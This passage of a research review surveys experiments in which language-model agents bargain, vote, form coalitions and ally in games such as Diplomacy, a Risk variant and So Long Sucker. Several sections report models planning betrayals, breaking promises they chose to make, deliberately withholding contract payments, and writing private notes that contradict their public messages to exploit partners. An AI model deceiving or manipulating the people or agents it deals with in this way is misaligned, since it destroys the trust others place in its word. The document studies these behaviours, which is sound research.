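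In another version of the game, the seller made the last offer. Without a contract, every seller now adapted the unit, asked for 21 or 22 and got it. Under the renegotiable option none did, because the buyer of an adapted unit could insist on paying 15, and the seller earned more by leaving the unit as it was and charging about 10. Only the right to name the price had changed, so the sellers were responding strategically. This is more demanding than raising an ultimatum offer, since the seller has to anticipate a choice that the buyer has not yet made. The games had fully stated rules, no conversation and a single final offer, so they don't show whether the same models would look ahead as reliably in a longer negotiation. The sellers' caution was correct in these games, but it cost the two firms a combined $4,000 in every game in which the buyer could name the price.

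## Voting rules and who gets left out

A proposer in the ultimatum game needs its one partner to accept the offer. In a three-party vote, unanimity requires both partners to accept, which gives each a veto, while majority rule requires only one.

A game from Ali's experiments shows how much this difference can matter. One party, the requester, publicly asked for the plan it wanted out of four. The proposer then put one of the four to a vote. If the vote failed, a fallback plan, also one of the four, took effect.

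| Plan | Proposer | Requester | Third party | Parties gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Unused compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Suppose each party votes for any plan that gives it more than its fallback and against any plan that gives it less. Under majority rule, the offered plan passes two votes to one. The proposer gets 77 and the requester gets 33, nine points less than it would get with no deal. The two plans that would make everyone better off give the proposer only 51 or 57, so it has no reason to offer them. The same reasoning underlies the Baron–Ferejohn prediction that a proposer under majority rule gives a share to only one partner.

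Under unanimity, the requester's no vote defeats the offered plan, so the proposer gets 41 from the fallback instead of 77. The proposer's best plan that can pass is now the compromise, worth 57. The payoffs in the table are the same, but the proposer no longer gains by excluding the requester.

The actual rule in this game was unanimity, but the proposer still offered 77/33/71. The requester voted no and the others voted yes, so everyone received the fallback. By ignoring the requester's veto, the proposer ended up with 41 points instead of the 57 it would have received under the compromise. The requester received five fewer points than under the compromise, and the third party received eight fewer.

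The offer might have made sense as a gamble that the requester would accept it. If the requester accepts with probability p, the offer is worth 41 + 36p points on average, which beats a certain 57 only when p is above 16/36, or about 44 percent. The proposer would have to expect the requester to give up nine points almost half the time, even though the requester was trying to get the best payoff for its own group.

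### GPT-4.1 under both rules

Ali's comparison of the two rules used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 18 games with eight plans each. The parties' interests were aligned in six games. The other 12 were conflict games, in which exactly one plan made all three parties better off. The proposer made an opening offer, and the other two parties each named a counteroffer at the same time. The game then continued in two versions. In one, the proposer saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other it also read their messages. Each version ended with a final offer and three votes, so the 12 conflict games produced 24 final offers under each rule.

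All 15 deals that passed under majority rule left one party below its fallback, while the two that passed under unanimity helped everyone. In the aligned games, the agents adopted the plan that was best for all in every vote under either rule, so they could reach unanimous agreement when their interests didn't conflict. Across all 18 games, the share of outcomes that harmed some party was 41.7 percentage points lower under unanimity than under majority rule, and the worst-off party's payoff was about five points higher on a 100-point scale. Reading the messages did not clearly change how much proposers conceded.

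The veto protected the party that stood to lose, but GPT-4.1 may not have adapted to it. When Ali recounted the majority-rule ballots as if all three votes were required, all 15 harmful deals failed, because the harmed party had voted no every time. Under unanimity, only one plan could pass, yet proposers put it to a final vote only twice, and the other two parties named it in none of their 24 counteroffers. Agents that ignored the voting rule when making offers would therefore have produced nearly the same results.

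Ali then returned to the same negotiations and asked GPT-4.1 for new final offers, which no one voted on. Some of the prompts included help that listed how many parties gained under each plan, repeated the number of votes needed, and told the proposer to assume that the others would vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 proposed the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the help. Across both rules, proposers with help were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for them among those that could pass. GPT-4.1 could usually find the right offer once the prompt told it how to predict the votes.

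### Good voters and poor proposers

In the four-plan games that followed, Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model also from 2025, played all three roles, and a plan always needed a unanimous vote to pass. As in the example, the proposer's favourite plan in every game harmed the requester, while two compromises helped everyone, one favouring the proposer and the other the requester.

In each game, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs and the same request. One copy also received a count of the parties that would gain under each plan. In the first 60 games, that copy also received a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, so either the counts or the reminder could have caused any improvement. Ali gave both copies the reminder in another 60 games, so that only the counts differed.

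| What the helped proposer saw in addition | Mutual gains passed without the addition | Mutual gains passed with it | Harmful offers by both copies | Harmful offers vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reminder | 1 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 82 | 82 |
| Counts only | 6 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 83 | 83 |

As voters, the Qwen agents made no mistakes that affected an outcome. All 75 offers that helped everyone passed, and the requester vetoed all 165 that would have lowered its score. But the task was easy, because each voter saw its own payoff under the offer next to its fallback and only had to compare the two numbers. Ali had also screened the models and admitted only one that rejected every losing offer when its vote was decisive, so the voting record is partly a result of that selection.

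The proposer had to predict how another party would make the same comparison, and it seldom did. Even with the reminder, the proposer without counts made an offer that harmed the requester in 54 of 60 games. In all 54, the requester had already named a plan that would have passed. The proposer and the requester were copies of one model, so the proposer failed to predict a refusal that it would have made in the requester's role.

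These proposers behaved much like the Row players in Foster's game, who pursued their own prize without considering how the other player would react. The prompt may have encouraged this, because a model told to get the best payoff for its group could take that to mean picking the largest number in its own column.

### What the counts changed

With the reminder held constant, 26 games reached a mutual gain only when the proposer saw the counts, and one did so only when the proposer didn't see them. Showing the counts raised the share of games with a mutual gain by 41.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 18.8 to 58.5), which chance is unlikely to explain. It is less clear whether the proposers were thinking more strategically.

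Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would offer one of them in 30 of 60 games on average. Proposers with counts did so in 31. The counts raised performance from far below chance to roughly chance. Granting the request would have put a plan that helped everyone to a vote in all 60 games.

A proposer that maximised its points and accounted for the veto would always offer the compromise that favoured itself, the plan worth 57 in the example. Qwen did this in 14 of 60 games with counts, close to the 15 expected from random choice. It offered the requester's preferred plan 17 times. Both compromises had a count of three, so a model that picked any plan marked "3" would split its choices about evenly between them, as Qwen did. Some of the 17 may also have been deference to the request, which would not be surprising in a model tuned to be agreeable.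 In the remaining 29 games the proposer still made the harmful offer, which was marked "2".

Showing the same counts under majority rule would help to separate these explanations. Two votes are then enough, so a proposer that counts votes should choose the plan marked "2" and collect 77, while one that follows the largest number would still choose a "3". Ali tested Qwen only under unanimity. GPT-4.1 received help under both rules, and its result is harder to attribute to following the largest number, but its prompt stated how the others would vote.

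These experiments cover a narrow range of bargaining situations. Each study used a single model in every role, told it to pursue its own group's payoff, and gave it a fixed set of options with known payoffs and one final offer. A proposer that can invent its own terms might find a compromise more easily, or might overlook it among far more possibilities. Neither model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The newer models that played the hold-up game predicted a buyer's later price almost without error, so the strongest current models may well notice a veto without help.

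### An older game with two vetoes

Proposers did better in an earlier and more elaborate negotiation. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted an exercise for teaching negotiation in which six parties bargain over a construction project. They must settle five issues, such as funding and environmental protection, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 turns of discussion, the company behind the project proposes a final deal. The company and the project's funder hold vetoes, and the deal passes if they and at least three of the other four parties reach their minimums. The company can therefore leave out any one of those four.

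When every agent was instructed to compromise, GPT-4 reached an acceptable deal in 81 percent of games, and the deal satisfied all six parties in 33 percent. In the remaining 48 percent of games, a deal passed that left at least one party below its minimum. The exclusion may not have been deliberate. By the original count, 55 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable, and only 12 of those satisfied everyone. A deal picked at random from the 55 would leave out at least one party 78 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the acceptable deals GPT-4 reached.

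The success rate fell sharply, to 27 percent, when the company had instructions to be greedy. In other games, one party had instructions to sabotage the deal by isolating another, and the success rate fell to about 60 percent. Targets named in the prompt also scored lower in the final deal.

The game measures something narrower than negotiation. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the parties do not actually vote. The software counts a party as accepting whenever the deal reaches its minimum, so only the company makes a binding choice. When they had GPT-4o mini play the company alone, without hearing from the other parties, it proposed an acceptable deal in nine of ten games after a single reply, compared with eight of ten after a full negotiation. Anyone can guess much of what the parties want from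 their public descriptions, such as that an environmental group wants strict protection and that neighbouring cities want compensation.

It therefore tests the skill that Ali's proposers lacked, working out what others will accept, rather than voting. The prompts also gave the agents a lot of help. In the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, Abdelnabi and colleagues told each agent to infer the others' preferences before choosing a deal. Without that step, success fell from 81 to 60 percent. As in Ali's follow-up with GPT-4.1, models proposed better deals when prompted to consider the other parties.

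Later models came closer to solving the original game. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran it 20 times with each of 14 models, most of them from 2024. Two open models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 reached acceptable deals, which need the support of at least five of the six parties, in 90 and 95 percent of games. They satisfied all six parties in 65 and 55 percent. Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small reached acceptable deals in 85 and 80 percent of games but never satisfied all six parties.

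These rankings depend heavily on the game. In another scenario with the same rules, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80 percent of attempts, while Mistral-Small failed every time. The replication also found errors in the scoring program, which accepted an earlier proposal when it could not read the company's final one. Under a simple mechanical rule, parties took turns adjusting a deal until it met their own minimum. This satisfied all six parties in 47 percent of cases, more often than GPT-4 had.

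The effects of greed only partly matched those found with GPT-4. A greedy company reduced Qwen2.5-72B's success from 85 to 50 percent, in line with the GPT-4 result. But a greedy environmental group raised success from 55 to 80 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 85 to 95 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. A greedy party of this type had lowered success for GPT-4. With 20 games per condition, the rise from 85 to 95 percent is a difference of two games.

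### How people use the same rules

People respond strongly to the voting rule, but they take time to learn that a majority can leave others out. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) had 105 people in Vienna divide a sum in groups of three. Anyone could make or accept an offer at any moment, and the sum shrank by 10 percent every ten seconds. Under unanimity, 90 percent of games ended in an equal three-way split. Under majority rule, 72 percent of games left one person with nothing, and this share rose from 37 percent in the first game to 84 percent in the twelfth.

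GPT-4.1 excluded parties without any practice, but it was instructed to pursue a selfish goal. Its menu also contained only one plan that helped everyone, whereas the people in Vienna could always choose an equal split. The harm differed too, since people excluded in Vienna gained nothing, while Ali's excluded parties ended up with less than their fallback.

Competition for partners also differed. In Vienna, the person who proposed the winning majority deal often received less than their partner. When two people are about to split the money evenly, the third can break up the pair only by offering one of them more than half. Ali's proposers controlled the final offer, so no rival could outbid them.

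Unanimity made agreement slower for people too. The groups in Vienna lost 15 percent of the available money under unanimity and 4 percent under majority rule. In Miller and Vanberg's more structured experiment, 87 percent of opening proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Part of that gap arises because unanimity requires more yes votes, but individual voters were also tougher. When an offer was exactly what the theory says a voter should accept, voters rejected it 64 percent of the time under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule.

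Miller and Vanberg suggest that voters under majority rule accept offers more readily because a voter who refuses may be left out of the next proposal, a risk that a voter with a veto does not face. On this account, the threat of exclusion changes how voters behave as well as how proposers do. Ali's games ended after one final vote, so they could not show whether language models respond this way.

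When the calculation gets difficult, people often choose partners by a visible sign of weakness. In one-round majority games at the University of California, Irvine, Agranov and colleagues found that 99 percent of students' offers to a single partner went to the weaker one. In two-round games, nearly two-thirds of such offers went to a partner who looked weak because of a low fallback payoff but was in fact strong because of who would propose next. Qwen seems to use the counts as a similar shortcut, relying on a displayed number instead of a forecast.

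Parties can also overlook an alliance that would protect them. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) let three people, A, B and C, bargain freely over which coalition to form and how to divide its earnings. In one game, all three together earn 120, A and B earn 90, A and C 70, B and C 50, and anyone left alone gets nothing. If somebody proposes 40 each, A and B can do better by leaving C out and taking 45 each. A division of 65 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C is safe, because no pair could earn more by itself than it already receives.

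If A, B and C divide their earnings 80/20/20, B and C could do better by leaving A out and taking 25 each. Yet Shinoda and Funaki found that most agreements a pair could have beaten by splitting its own earnings equally survived because people ignored BC, the least valuable pair. Otherwise, people used equal splits as an important reference point in judging whether a deal was good enough.

A party's fallback payoff can help it under one voting rule and hurt it under the other. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, work through a case in which three parties divide a sum of 1 and each is equally likely to propose. If a vote fails, there is a one-in-three chance that talks end for good, leaving two parties with nothing and the third with one half.

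Under unanimity, each party can expect its fallback plus an equal share of what agreement adds. Agreement adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the expected payoffs are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Under majority rule, the party with the high fallback needs a larger offer to vote yes, because after a rejection it can expect (2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3, while each of the others can expect (2/3)(3/8) = 1/4. The other two therefore make their offers to each other and leave it out. It earns something only when it proposes, which gives it (1/3)(3/4) = 1/4 on average, against 3/8 for each of the others.

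A proposer that understood both rules would offer the party with the high fallback a large share under unanimity and exclude it under majority rule. Games with one high fallback would therefore test language models better than the example from the Qwen games, where the three fallbacks are almost equal. The 240 students in Bilbao who played such games behaved partly in this way. They offered the high-fallback party more under unanimity and excluded it more often under majority rule, but its average earnings under majority rule were significantly lower only in the most unequal condition, with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60 out of 100.

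## Forming, keeping and breaking alliances

The coalitions in the voting games last for one ballot, and the rules enforce the result. Alliances that last several turns usually have no such enforcement. Each party helps the other because it expects more help later, and either can stop at any time.

Suppose two players each gain a net 2 points per turn by helping each other. Either could instead attack the other for a one-time gain of 10, but the help would then end. With eight turns left, continuing to help earns 16 points, so it is better than attacking. With four turns left, it earns only 8, so attacking is better. A partner who expects this has a reason to attack a turn earlier, and if both know when the game will end, the same reasoning can lead them to attack on the first turn. Alliances last longer when the end is uncertain or when other players would stop trusting a traitor.

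An ally that responds to incentives should behave differently as the end of the game approaches, or as its partner runs out of things to offer. Most studies of language models instead count how often allies break promises, which is easier to measure but doesn't show why they break them.

### What makes a group stable

Economists use hedonic games to study who joins whom. In these games, each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A partition is a way of dividing all the agents into groups. The numbers in the following example are what each agent gets from each group it could belong to.

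| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | – |
| A and C | 3 | – | 3 |
| B and C | – | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move by itself, either into another group or out on its own. Putting all three together is Nash-stable, because anyone who left would drop from 4 to 2. Pairing A with C and leaving B alone is unstable, because A would rather join B and get 5.

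Nash stability does not account for agents who leave together. A partition is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group in which all of them do better. The group of three is not core-stable, because A and B can leave and get 5 each. The resulting partition is core-stable but not Nash-stable, because C would still prefer to join them and get 4. Under the Nash definition, C's preference counts even though A and B would lose by letting C in. An alliance of two that excludes a third, the usual outcome under majority rule, can therefore be core-stable without being Nash-stable.

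Some games have no Nash-stable partition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak agent earns 0.25 alone, and each earns about 0.32 if they pair up. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

### Six agents choosing their groups

Guo and colleagues had six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. The value of a group S with k members was

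v(S) = (average over the three skills of the best score in the group) − 0.15 × k^1.3.

A coalition needs only one expert per skill, so a second good mathematician adds nothing, and each extra member makes coordination harder. Members split the coalition's value, v(S), equally.

In each round, every agent saw the current partition and the task, then chose whether to stay in its group or move to an alternative. Only one agent could move per round. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers then tested for Nash stability by asking every agent three times about each alternative and taking the majority answer. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 in each of six conditions, two of which used random or greedy assignment for comparison.

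When the prompt only asked for a preference, 41.8 percent of episodes ended in a Nash-stable partition. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 percent. It rose to 73.2 percent with a more detailed prompt that told agents to list each member's skills, look for strengths and gaps, estimate the group's performance, assess the cost of coordination and then state a preference. Removing the step that directed agents' attention to what members could add to one another lowered stability by 7.8 points. The detailed prompt did not tell agents to ally, and they could answer that they were indifferent.

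These percentages depend entirely on the models' stated preferences. An agent that always chose its present group would pass every stability check, even if it would earn much more elsewhere. By the study's formula, each of the six agents would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, no more than 0.19 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore six agents working alone, but under the detailed prompt the average group had 2.1 members.

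The agents could hardly have worked this out, because the printed prompt gives an agent its own scores and each group's best score for each skill, but not the formula or the cost of coordination. Their choices still correlated with the formula's ranking of groups, at 0.58 with the plain question and 0.71 with the detailed prompt. This could happen if they avoided large groups, which have the lowest payoffs, but did not avoid pairs.

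Guo and colleagues also varied the cost of coordination. As its coefficient rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the average group shrank from 2.4 to 1.8 members. The printed version of the prompt has no field for this cost, so the change is not good evidence of a response to the incentive.

The consistency of the models' answers explains the improvement better. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 64 percent of the time with the plain question and 86 percent with the detailed prompt, and across the conditions stability rose almost exactly in line with agreement. The detailed prompt seems to have given the models a procedure that made their stated preferences steadier, which could happen without the models responding to the gains from an alliance. There is also reason for some caution about the figures, because *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a later paper, gives the same 73.2 and 58.4 percent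 for tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the original study, 73.2 percent is the result for six agents, while four agents reached 82.3 percent and eight reached 64.8 percent.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. The first player to control 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to a different player. Taking a defended territory requires support, so players need each other, but nothing forces them to keep their promises to help.

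Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose models play the board game Diplomacy without special training, by describing the board in text and collecting each model's messages and orders. In their prompt, they set "world domination" as the goal and told models to expand aggressively. They did not tell models to form alliances, but they did ask for several messages per round and had each model rate its rivals on a scale from "Enemy" to "Ally".

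To measure reliability, the researchers followed four models that played France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them by type. Another compared them with the next set of orders and marked each promise as kept or broken. Whether a promise was kept depended more on its type than on the model that made it, though the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi K2.

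| Promises broken (%) | Staying out of a conflict | Defence or non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | 60 | 66 |
| Qwen3 | 25 | 34 | 62 | 74 |
| Mistral Small | 23 | 29 | 78 | 76 |
| Kimi K2 | 30 | 49 | 62 | 72 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how their promises would limit them strategically and broke the most restrictive ones. But a model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and many of the tested models, especially the small ones, ordered more than half their units to hold. Keeping a promise of support requires giving the right order to the right unit on the right turn. The models rarely gave support orders, and often got them wrong when they did.

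The counting method also counts mistakes as betrayals. The judge's instructions treated phrases such as "Let's..." as possible commitments and a failure to act as a broken promise. Across the models in the benchmark, the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of orders as invalid. When a model wrote its orders, it saw only a summary of the negotiation that it had written earlier, so it could easily lose track of a promise. The judging was also uncertain. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84 percent of a sample of 50 messages, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and all three could make the same errors.

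The scope of a pact can be unclear even to the models that made it. In *Agent Island* (2026), a game in which players vote to eliminate one another, one model wrote in its reasoning that it had an understanding from Round 2 not to vote against a rival, but that it was "unclear if it extends to Round 3". The model decided to vote against a player it had no pact with. If it had voted against the rival, anyone judging the vote would have had to decide whether the pact still applied.

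Inconsistency is a weaker explanation for broken non-aggression promises, because breaking one generally requires ordering an attack. Kimi K2 broke defensive promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, Kimi played France and demanded concessions from Italy, played by a small model. Italy complied fully, and Kimi later invaded. Kimi wrote in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would prepare for further expansion. The attack was clearly deliberate, although the diary doesn't show that Kimi already planned it when it made the agreement.

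In another game Kimi, playing Turkey, gave Constantinople to OpenAI's o3 in return for a ceasefire, and o3 later eliminated Kimi. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. They may be right, but the two games also differed in the country Kimi played and its position on the board.

Good relations may also lower a model's score. When the researchers turned off negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that negotiation made o3 less likely to take territory from players it was on good terms with.

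People break alliances in this game too. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online human games, found that a friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35 percent chance of ending, compared with 23 percent for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Gemini's rate is also 35 percent, but it counts promises that didn't match the next set of orders, and the end of a friendship is a much bigger event.

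*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares what people and models say to their partners. It sorts messages by eight tactics, such as discussing moves, sharing information, building rapport and offering reassurance. Among people, discussing moves and building rapport correlated most strongly with gaining supply centres, at 0.24 and 0.20. Three small models then each took a player's place at 1,000 moments in human games, writing one reply each time. The models were prompted to balance immediate gains against long-term relationships, which encouraged alliances.

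The 24-billion-parameter Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it. All three models had trouble matching how people reassure others and express personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 human messages from successful phases of play brought the models closer to the human mix. The models did not play out the games, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that talks more like a human ally is more likely to keep an alliance.

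### Which broken promises are planned

Recording a model's intentions before it speaks helps separate planned betrayal from inconsistency. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked agents to write a private plan, announce a move publicly and then choose an action after seeing everyone's announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each played six games in groups of five copies, for ten rounds at a time. Agents had to make announcements but did not have to follow them or form alliances. The researchers counted a broken announcement as planned if the agent's private plan named a different move from the one it announced.

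Each model's honesty varied widely between games. Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, but broke 61.9 percent in a game where one player must take a loss to save everybody. Where models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements were planned.

A model can plan a lie without betraying the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all of them would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 percent by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Its five copies earned about 3 points each, while GPT-5.2's copies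 earned 2.

Unplanned deviations can be strategic too. In a game where one player had to pay to save everybody, GPT-5.2's private plan included the deviation in only 4.5 percent of the cases where it broke its announcement. But the agents saw the other announcements before acting, and an agent has a good reason to depart from its plan if another has volunteered. The private plans are also text that the model generated, so they may not reveal what caused the action.

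In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to nine models instead of letting them choose their own. The models departed from these announcements in 56.6 percent of cases, mostly without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Ignoring an assigned announcement is weaker evidence of bad faith than breaking a promise the model chose to make.

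Newer models sometimes break agreements once their partner has nothing left to offer. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models act as customers and suppliers under written contracts. As a customer dealing with a cooperative supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the agreement in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. An analysis of the agents' reasoning, assisted by a language model, classified 93.6 percent of the customers' violations as deliberate, compared with 55.6 percent of the suppliers'. Agents still broke contracts when their chance of being able to satisfy the terms rose from 55 to 95 percent, so the difficulty of complying does not explain the violations.

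### Secret objectives and private talks

In *Cooperate to Compete*, a game based on Risk, four players fight over a map with four regions. Each has a secret objective of controlling two diagonally opposite regions. There are only two such pairs, so every rival wants either the same two regions or the other two. A rival who wants the other two is a more natural ally, but only the first player to complete an objective wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Each turn, a player can place up to two troops on another player's territory and start one private conversation of up to eight messages, but any deals players make are not binding.

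O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had 40 people play 82 games, each against three AI opponents. They then repeated the 82 starting positions with only AI players, using a mix of six models ranging from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran a separate set of games to measure Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rules told the models to "form alliances" through a tool named "collude", so the deals they made and whether they kept them are more informative than the fact that they allied.

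| | People | Mixture of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to give troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

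The paper also gives the human deal rate as 83.5 percent in one place, still well below the models' rate. People drove harder bargains, obtaining more than five promises of troops for every one they made. They also switched more freely between talking to opponents and attacking them than the mixture of models did, though Gemini was as flexible as people.

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the models. The evidence is clear only in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mixture of models was about five points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). A player can also carry out every deal with an ally while hiding its objective from them. Gemini kept 78 percent of its agreements, but a model acting as judge found deception in 31 percent of Gemini's negotiations based on its private notes, compared with 20 percent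 for the mixture.

In further games, the researchers barred one player from negotiating, and its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. The other three could still make deals, so the drop includes the effect of facing possible alliances as well as the loss of help. Telling an agent to stay with a single partner raised the share of agreements it kept from 71 to 77 percent, but its win rate of 16.7 percent was not clearly different from normal.

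The agents could also have used their alliances better. Telling an agent either to make more ambitious demands or to ask for more troops raised its win rate to 30.9 percent, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. The instruction to deceive increased the share of negotiations in which it did so from 21 to 83 percent, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 71 to 62 percent. Without these instructions, the agents were more accommodating and more honest than was best for winning, at least against other models.

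These experiments show that agents benefit from having allies and that a prompt can change how an agent treats them. They don't test whether agents choose and keep allies based on how useful those allies are. Because the game assigns objectives at random, the same records could help answer this. Researchers could compare how often an agent keeps its word to rivals whose objectives include its regions with how often it does so to other rivals.

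### A game that requires betrayal

The mathematicians Mel Hausner, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik invented So Long Sucker in 1950. Sharan (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, describes it as a game of temporary alliances and inevitable betrayal. Four players start with chips of their own colour, and the last player remaining wins. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of the endgame, a player can win with no chips left.

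In January 2026 a forum post, also titled *So Long Sucker*, reported 162 games among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The post quotes no instruction to form alliances, but the game's rules make allies useful, and a player who wants to win must eventually turn on them. GPT-OSS won 67 percent of games that lasted about 17 turns but 10 percent of those that lasted about 54. Gemini's win rate rose from 9 percent in the shorter games to 90 percent in the longer ones.

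Gemini often proposed an "alliance bank", offering to hold other players' chips and return them later, and then announced that the bank was closed. In 107 cases, a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one of these, a model planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. GPT-OSS never used its private notes, so comparing notes with messages cannot show whether it planned its betrayals.

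This small experiment shows that an unmodified model can invent a cooperative arrangement and use it to exploit its partners. It is poor evidence of how often models would do this in other settings, because the game rewards betrayal and the opponents were weak. A reader who tried playing against Kimi found that it kept losing track of who held which chips, and the author agreed this was a problem. Another reader pointed out that winning requires betrayal but may not require lying, since players could bargain openly about the risk of being betrayed.

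Gemini behaved very differently in 16 games against copies of itself. The copies never mentioned the alliance bank and referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. The author concludes that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker players. Alternatively, copies of one model may readily accept each other's suggestions, so once one proposes taking turns, the rest agree before an alliance can form against a single player. An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by keeping the same opponents and changing only the prompt's description of their ability.

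## Reputation, sanctions and removal from the group

An agent that breaks a promise gains immediately, but it may lose later if the others refuse to deal with it, fine it or vote it out. Whether the risk of that loss makes it keep its promises depends on how large the gain and the loss are and how long the parties expect to keep interacting.

Economists often study this with the public goods game. In one version, each of five players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one they put in. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. A free-rider who puts in nothing while the other four put in everything keeps 20 tokens and receives 25.6 from the pool, for a total of 45.6. The one-time gain from free-riding, g, is therefore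 13.6 tokens.

Suppose the others then exclude the free-rider for good. It now has only its own 20 tokens per round, so it loses b = 12 tokens in every round that follows. If another round follows each one with probability p, the expected loss is

pb + p²b + p³b + … = pb/(1 − p),

and free-riding does not pay when

g < pb/(1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the expected loss is 9 × 12 = 108 tokens, far more than the gain. With p = 0.5, it is 12 tokens, slightly less than the gain. The expected loss equals the gain when p = g/(g + b), or about 0.53.

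Exclusion is rarely certain, however. If the others exclude a free-rider only with probability q, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and at p = 0.9 free-riding is profitable unless q is at least 13.6/108, about 13 percent. Exclusion also has to depend on behaviour, because nobody has a reason to contribute if contributors are just as likely to be excluded. Finally, the others must be willing to exclude the free-rider. Here they would be, since the four contributors get 32 tokens each if they share the pool without the free-rider, instead of 25.6. Fines are harder to sustain, because whoever imposes one usually pays for it while the whole group benefits.

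Showing that such a threat works requires comparing the same game with and without it, and only some of the experiments with language models include that comparison.

### Records and gossip

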